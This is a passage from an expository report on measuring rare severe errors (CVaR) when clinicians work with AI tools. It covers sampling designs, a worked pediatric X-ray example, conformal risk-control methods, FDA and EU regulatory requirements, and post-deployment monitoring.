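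Heavy seeding can therefore make a team look better than it normally is. That matters less if the seeding is permanent, since the test then measures the team under its normal working conditions. Many countries already require something similar at airports, where software projects images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags and tells screeners when they have found one. But the results would apply only to dangers like the seeded ones, and permanent seeding can also increase false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) increased the share of images with targets from 4% to 44% in a laboratory version of breast screening. When the targets were realistic, people found more of them but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with targets from those without did not convincingly improve.

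### Stratifying by difficulty

A study can include more difficult cancers without including more cancers overall. Suppose that 1% of patients have cancer and one cancer in ten is difficult. Researchers would need about 50,000 randomly sampled cases to include 50 difficult cancers. If they kept the share of cancers at 1% but chose only difficult ones, they would need 5,000 cases. They would also have to include some easier cancers to estimate the overall rate, so the total would be higher than 5,000.

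Reweighting then assumes that people do equally well on each kind of cancer in the test and in the field, as the Strigini model's case-mix formula does. Keeping cancers rare makes this more plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because the AI will probably miss more of the difficult cancers, and readers who notice may trust it less. The strata also need to be narrow enough that "difficult" means the same thing in both places. Researchers should define them by features such as tumor size or tissue density, not by how readers did in the test.

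Even 5,000 readings may be too many for a small study. Evans and colleagues decided against running a low-prevalence laboratory test partly because it would have required thousands of normal mammograms.

### Simulated users

Simulated users are much cheaper than clinicians. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to whole conversations by having a program play the user, but they haven't tested this. The program would respond to each answer from the altered model, and researchers would weight each conversation by the probabilities of all the AI's answers in it.

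The weights correct for the altered AI but not for an unrealistic simulated user. If real clinicians catch 80% of an AI's errors and simulated clinicians catch 90%, the estimated rate of joint failures will be half the true rate, however many conversations the researchers run. The method therefore assumes that simulated users respond to misleading output as people do, and there is little data to check this because such output is rare.

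It is safer to use simulated users only to select the cases and have real people make the decisions. Researchers could run the simulation on 100,000 cases, sort them by how often the simulated users fail, and give clinicians a sample with extra cases from the riskiest group. If the simulation is wrong about which cases are risky, the study becomes less efficient, but its weights remain correct as long as every case has a known chance of selection. The clinicians would still see an unusual mix of cases, so researchers would need to check some results against cases seeded into routine work.

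## What should a study report, and when is that enough to deploy?

Once a hospital has collected enough difficult cases, it still has to decide which figures to publish and what result would justify using the AI. A hypothetical study shows how much a hospital can conclude from one sample.

### A worked example

A children's hospital collects 2,000 consecutive X-rays, 100 of which show intussusception. One radiologist reads each X-ray without the AI, and another reads it with the AI's prompt. Before the readings, experts grade how harmful it would be to miss each case. They assign a loss of 10 if a miss would only delay recovery and 100 if the child would probably lose part of the bowel or die.

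| Outcome | Loss | Human alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | 0 | 1,685 | 1,840 |
| Unnecessary ultrasound | 1 | 285 | 133 |
| Moderate miss | 10 | 24 | 19 |
| Severe miss | 100 | 6 | 8 |

The team makes about half as many errors as the human alone, but its total loss is almost the same (1,123 versus 1,125). The worst 1% is 20 X-rays. For the human alone, these are six severe misses and 14 moderate ones, so CVaR is (600 + 140) / 20 = 37. For the team, it is (800 + 120) / 20 = 46.

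The AI by itself is right on 1,790 X-rays. The next table compares its answers with the radiologists' decisions:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone right | 1,535 | 150 |
| Human alone wrong | 255 | 60 |
| Team right | 1,720 | 120 |
| Team wrong | 70 | 90 |

The hospital could then publish these results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Question | Measure | Human alone | Team | Enough cases to compare? |
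|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often is the decision right? | Accuracy | 84.3% (82.7 to 85.8) | 92.0% (90.8 to 93.2) | Yes |
| How much harm does an average case involve? | Mean loss | 0.56 (0.32 to 0.81) | 0.56 (0.28 to 0.84) | No |
| How often does a severe miss happen? | Severe-error rate | 0.30% (0.11 to 0.65) | 0.40% (0.17 to 0.79) | No |
| How bad are the worst 1% of cases? | CVaR at 1% | 37 (20 to 69) | 46 (26 to 81) | No |
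| How often are the AI and the person both wrong? | Joint failures | 3.0% (2.3 to 3.7) | 4.5% (3.6 to 5.4) | Yes |
| How do people do when the AI is wrong? | Accuracy on those cases | 71% (65 to 78) | 57% (50 to 64) | Yes |

The study shows that the AI makes radiologists more accurate overall but less accurate when the AI is wrong. It doesn't show whether the AI makes severe misses more or less common, because chance could easily produce a difference between six severe misses and eight. The numbers in the two-by-two table are also too small to compare: of the 20 sick children the AI missed, the radiologists alone missed 10 and the team missed 14.

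The estimate of mean loss is also imprecise, because eight X-rays account for 71% of the team's total loss. Weighting errors by harm makes an average more relevant, but it makes the estimate of that average less certain.

As with Team B, CVaR adds little information beyond the severe-error rate, and its interval comes from the interval for that rate. All these intervals treat the readings as independent. Allowing for differences between radiologists would probably widen them.

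### Turning a tail figure into a rule

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a procedure for deciding whether an AI agent, together with the people who review its work, is reliable enough to deploy. An appendix explains how to apply it to CVaR. Before looking at the test results, the organization fixes four things:

- the loss for each outcome
- the tail fraction
- the *tolerance*, which is the highest CVaR it will accept
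- the confidence level

The system passes only if the upper confidence bound on CVaR is within the tolerance. If too few cases fall in the tail to give a precise bound, the result is "insufficient evidence", and the organization must not relax the tolerance to get a pass.

Chatrath and colleagues calculate the upper bound by *bootstrapping*. For the invented study, this means drawing 2,000 X-rays at random, with replacement, from the original 2,000 and calculating CVaR for that sample. Each draw keeps readings from the same patient together. After thousands of repetitions, the 95th percentile of the resulting CVaR values is the upper bound.

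Suppose the hospital set a tolerance of 50. The team's estimate of 46 is within it, but the bootstrap bound is about 68, so the team doesn't pass. If the estimate stayed at 46, bringing the bound below 50 would take about 55,000 X-rays.

Bootstrapping has a serious weakness when severe errors are rare. If the study had contained 27 moderate misses and no severe ones, no resample could contain a severe miss, and the upper bound on CVaR would be 10. By the rule of three, the true severe-error rate could still be as high as 0.15%, which would make CVaR 23.5. Chatrath and colleagues partly address this by requiring researchers to report how many cases contributed to the tail. Also calculating a separate bound from the number of severe errors would be safer.

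Their own experiment applied the procedure to accuracy rather than CVaR. Sixteen AI systems answered questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Answers below a confidence threshold went to human review. The researchers used 375 cases to choose each system's threshold and another 375 to test it against a target of 76% accuracy. GLM-5.2 reached 76.2% but failed because the lower confidence bound on its accuracy was 72.5%.

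### Assuming that human review works

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers in that experiment would get 90% of cases right, instead of having people review them, and they describe every pass as conditional on that assumption. They also calculate the lowest review accuracy at which each system would still pass, which was 69% for Claude Opus 5 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. GPT-5.6-Luna would therefore fail if reviewers were two percentage points less accurate than assumed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only by sending every case to review, so its 90% accuracy was the accuracy assumed for the reviewers.

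The appendix includes the same warning about tail figures, which can depend even more on this assumption. Suppose an AI makes 40 severe errors in 2,000 cases, and each error causes a loss of 100. All 40 go to a reviewer, and nothing else goes wrong.

| Assumption about review | CVaR at 1% |
|---|---|
| Each reviewed error counts as its average loss of 10, if reviewers catch 90% | 10 |
| Reviewers catch 36 errors and miss four | 20 |
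| Reviewers catch 20 errors and miss 20 | 100 |

The first row shows that averaging over the reviewer's success can hide half the tail. The third row shows the result if reviewers succeed much less often than assumed, which is plausible because tie-breakers in the confirmation-tree simulation rejected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers.

### Conformal tail risk control

A confidence bound can also help to choose a system's settings. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use one to decide how strictly to filter a language model's responses. An automatic scorer rates each response for toxicity, and the filter blocks any response that scores above a threshold. The method sets the threshold in four steps:

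1. Generate several responses to each of a sample of prompts, and have people rate how harmful each response is.
2. For each possible threshold, find the most harmful response to each prompt that the filter would let through. Its rating is the loss.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of those losses.
4. Start with the strictest threshold and loosen it as far as possible without letting the bound exceed the tolerance.

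At a 95% confidence level, the chance of choosing a threshold whose true CVaR exceeds the tolerance is at most about 5%. This bound holds even if the automatic scores match human ratings poorly, but the filter then has to block more responses.

The guarantee requires that the prompts are independent and come from the same population as those in later use, that the ratings have an upper limit, and that loosening the filter never reduces the loss. The main version is reliable only in large samples and assumes that losses vary continuously, which severity grades don't.

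Chen and colleagues also test stricter bounds that don't depend on a large-sample approximation. With 2,000 cases, one of them, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound, allows for an error of about 3 percentage points in the share of cases below any given loss. That error is larger than a 1% tail, so calculating the bound means using the worst possible loss for the whole tail. In the invented study, the bound would be 100 whatever the results.

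In the experiments, all versions kept CVaR within the tolerance on new prompts. But the tail fractions were 10%, 25% and 50%, and the ratings came from another AI model instead of people, so the experiments don't show how well the method works for the worst 1% or with human ratings.

### When people react to the threshold

A hospital might use this method to decide which X-rays an AI may clear without a radiologist. If the hospital raised the threshold so that the AI cleared more of them, the remaining X-rays would include a larger share of sick children, and radiologists might become more willing to report the condition, as in the experiments on rare targets. Their trust in the AI might also change. Losses recorded at the old threshold therefore wouldn't reliably predict losses at the new one, and letting the AI clear more X-rays could even reduce some losses.

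Newer methods relax some of the assumptions. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) covers losses that can rise or fall as the threshold changes, and uses reweighting when the population changes. Large weights may require more data, and reweighting, like targeted sampling, can't correct for changes in people's behavior.

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) deals with reactions directly. Its method starts at the safest threshold, collects data while that threshold is in use, and then loosens it slightly, repeating this with new data at each step. Each step includes a safety margin for how much people might react. The method also works for CVaR, but in the version the paper tests, the required margin is 1/α times as large as for the mean, so it would be 100 times as large for the worst 1%.

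Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated credit applicants who changed their applications to win approval. Applying it to radiologists is a reasonable extension, but nobody knows in advance how strongly they would react. If a hospital underestimated their reaction, the margin would be too small. A very large margin might stop the hospital from loosening the threshold at all.

### How a tail rule can mislead

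Choosing α after seeing the results can change the conclusion. For the invented study:

| Tail fraction | CVaR, human alone | CVaR, team |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.4% | 77.5 | 100 |
| 1% | 37 | 46 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Someone who wanted to approve the AI could report the first or last row, and someone who opposed it could report the second. Choosing the tolerance afterward would be just as misleading, because a limit of 70 would let the team pass.

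A rule can also hold the AI to a standard that nobody applies to current practice. The upper bound on CVaR for the human alone is 55, which also exceeds the tolerance of 50. If the hospital tested only the team, it would reject the AI and keep a practice that would have failed the same test.

Where people already make the decision without AI, limiting how much worse the team may be than people alone is fairer than setting a fixed tolerance, but the evidence is no easier to collect. In this study the team's CVaR is 9 points higher, with a 95% interval from about 24 points lower to 42 points higher. Ruling out an increase of more than 10 points would take about 40,000 X-rays in each condition, even if both had the team's current severe-error rate.

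The third danger is that a team can reduce severe errors by raising far too many alarms. Suppose a more sensitive version of the AI leads to three severe misses, 19 moderate ones and 760 unnecessary ultrasounds. CVaR at 1% falls to 23.5, with a bootstrap bound of about 37, so this version passes. But the extra ultrasounds, which CVaR at 1% does not count, lower accuracy to 61% and raise mean loss from 0.56 to 0.63.

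These figures could understate the actual harm. Radiologists who see mostly false prompts may start to ignore them, and a crowded ultrasound department may delay care for children who weren't in the study. A hospital should therefore limit false alarms or mean loss as well as CVaR.

Common, minor errors are a strong reason to keep averages in the report, because they can do a lot of harm in total and a study can usually measure how often they happen. In the example, the AI's clearest benefit is that it reduced unnecessary ultrasounds from 285 to 133. If a larger study found that severe misses were equally common in both conditions, that benefit would be a good reason to use the AI.

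### What regulators ask for

*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes the rules for medical image analyzers, which are software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images. Manufacturers must show that the device improves readers' performance, using appropriate measures of diagnostic accuracy. They must also test enough cases from important groups, such as patients with other diseases, to estimate performance in each.

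The guidance isn't binding. It recommends a main measure based on the *ROC curve*, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It also recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity at the threshold clinicians would use. Researchers should normally compare readers with and without the device, specify the analysis in advance, and calculate intervals that allow for differences between readers and between cases.

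These are good requirements for a team study, but none of the recommended measures accounts for severity or focuses on the worst outcomes. The guidance allows studies to include additional difficult cases, but advises against selecting them by how well the device performed. This prevents manufacturers from choosing flattering cases, but it also discourages researchers from adding cases that the AI got wrong, which would help measure how people respond to its errors. A separate stress test could include those cases without affecting the main result.

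The FDA (2026) is also considering how to regulate generative AI devices and published a discussion paper in August. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the proposed framework assesses a device's risk by considering how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Neither factor measures how often severe outcomes happen.

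The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is less specific about measurement. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and their instructions to state the relevant accuracy metrics. Article 14 requires human oversight, and overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias and override the system. Neither article requires a tail measure or a measure of the joint accuracy of the person and the AI. But Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, which could include a limit on CVaR.

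These obligations don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and August 2, 2028 for products, including medical devices, covered by the laws in Annex I.

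### Adding cases after deployment

Most AI medical devices reach hospitals without evidence about rare harm. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 FDA-authorized devices to registered prospective trials. Three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

Routine use can supply the missing cases. If ten hospitals each read 2,000 X-rays a year with the AI from the invented study, they would collect the 55,000 needed to test the tolerance of 50 in a little under three years. They would have to follow up the children they sent home, since a miss may be discovered only when a child returns or goes to another hospital.

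The hospitals would also need a comparison, because once every radiologist uses the AI, nobody can tell how often severe misses would have happened without it. The hospitals could introduce the AI at different times, or randomly assign some X-rays to readings without it. Older records are a weaker alternative, because patients and treatments may have changed.

A 95% bound allows a 5% chance of error at a single check, so a hospital that checks the results every month and stops at the first pass has a higher chance of approving an unsafe system. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes bounds that remain valid however often researchers check. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a system as conditions change to control CVaR. The method may still respond slowly to a new danger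 because tail events are rare.

Software updates may be the biggest obstacle. Chatrath and colleagues say that a material change to the AI, its tools or the population requires a new test. If the manufacturer replaces the model every year, a three-year count combines data from three different systems.

Monitoring can still detect a large deterioration before there is enough data to prove the system is safe. A hospital that expects eight severe misses a year could investigate if it found 15. Chance alone would produce 15 or more in less than 2% of years. If the true rate had doubled, the hospital would have about a 63% chance of reaching 15 within the year.

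National monitoring could combine the counts from many hospitals. When the FDA refused in April 2026 to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale, it cited the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that regulators have had no central way to track AI devices in use, and that the FDA has now commissioned a monitoring system. To measure the worst cases for human-AI teams, such a system would need to record the AI's output, the clinician's decision, any harm to the patient and the software version in use.
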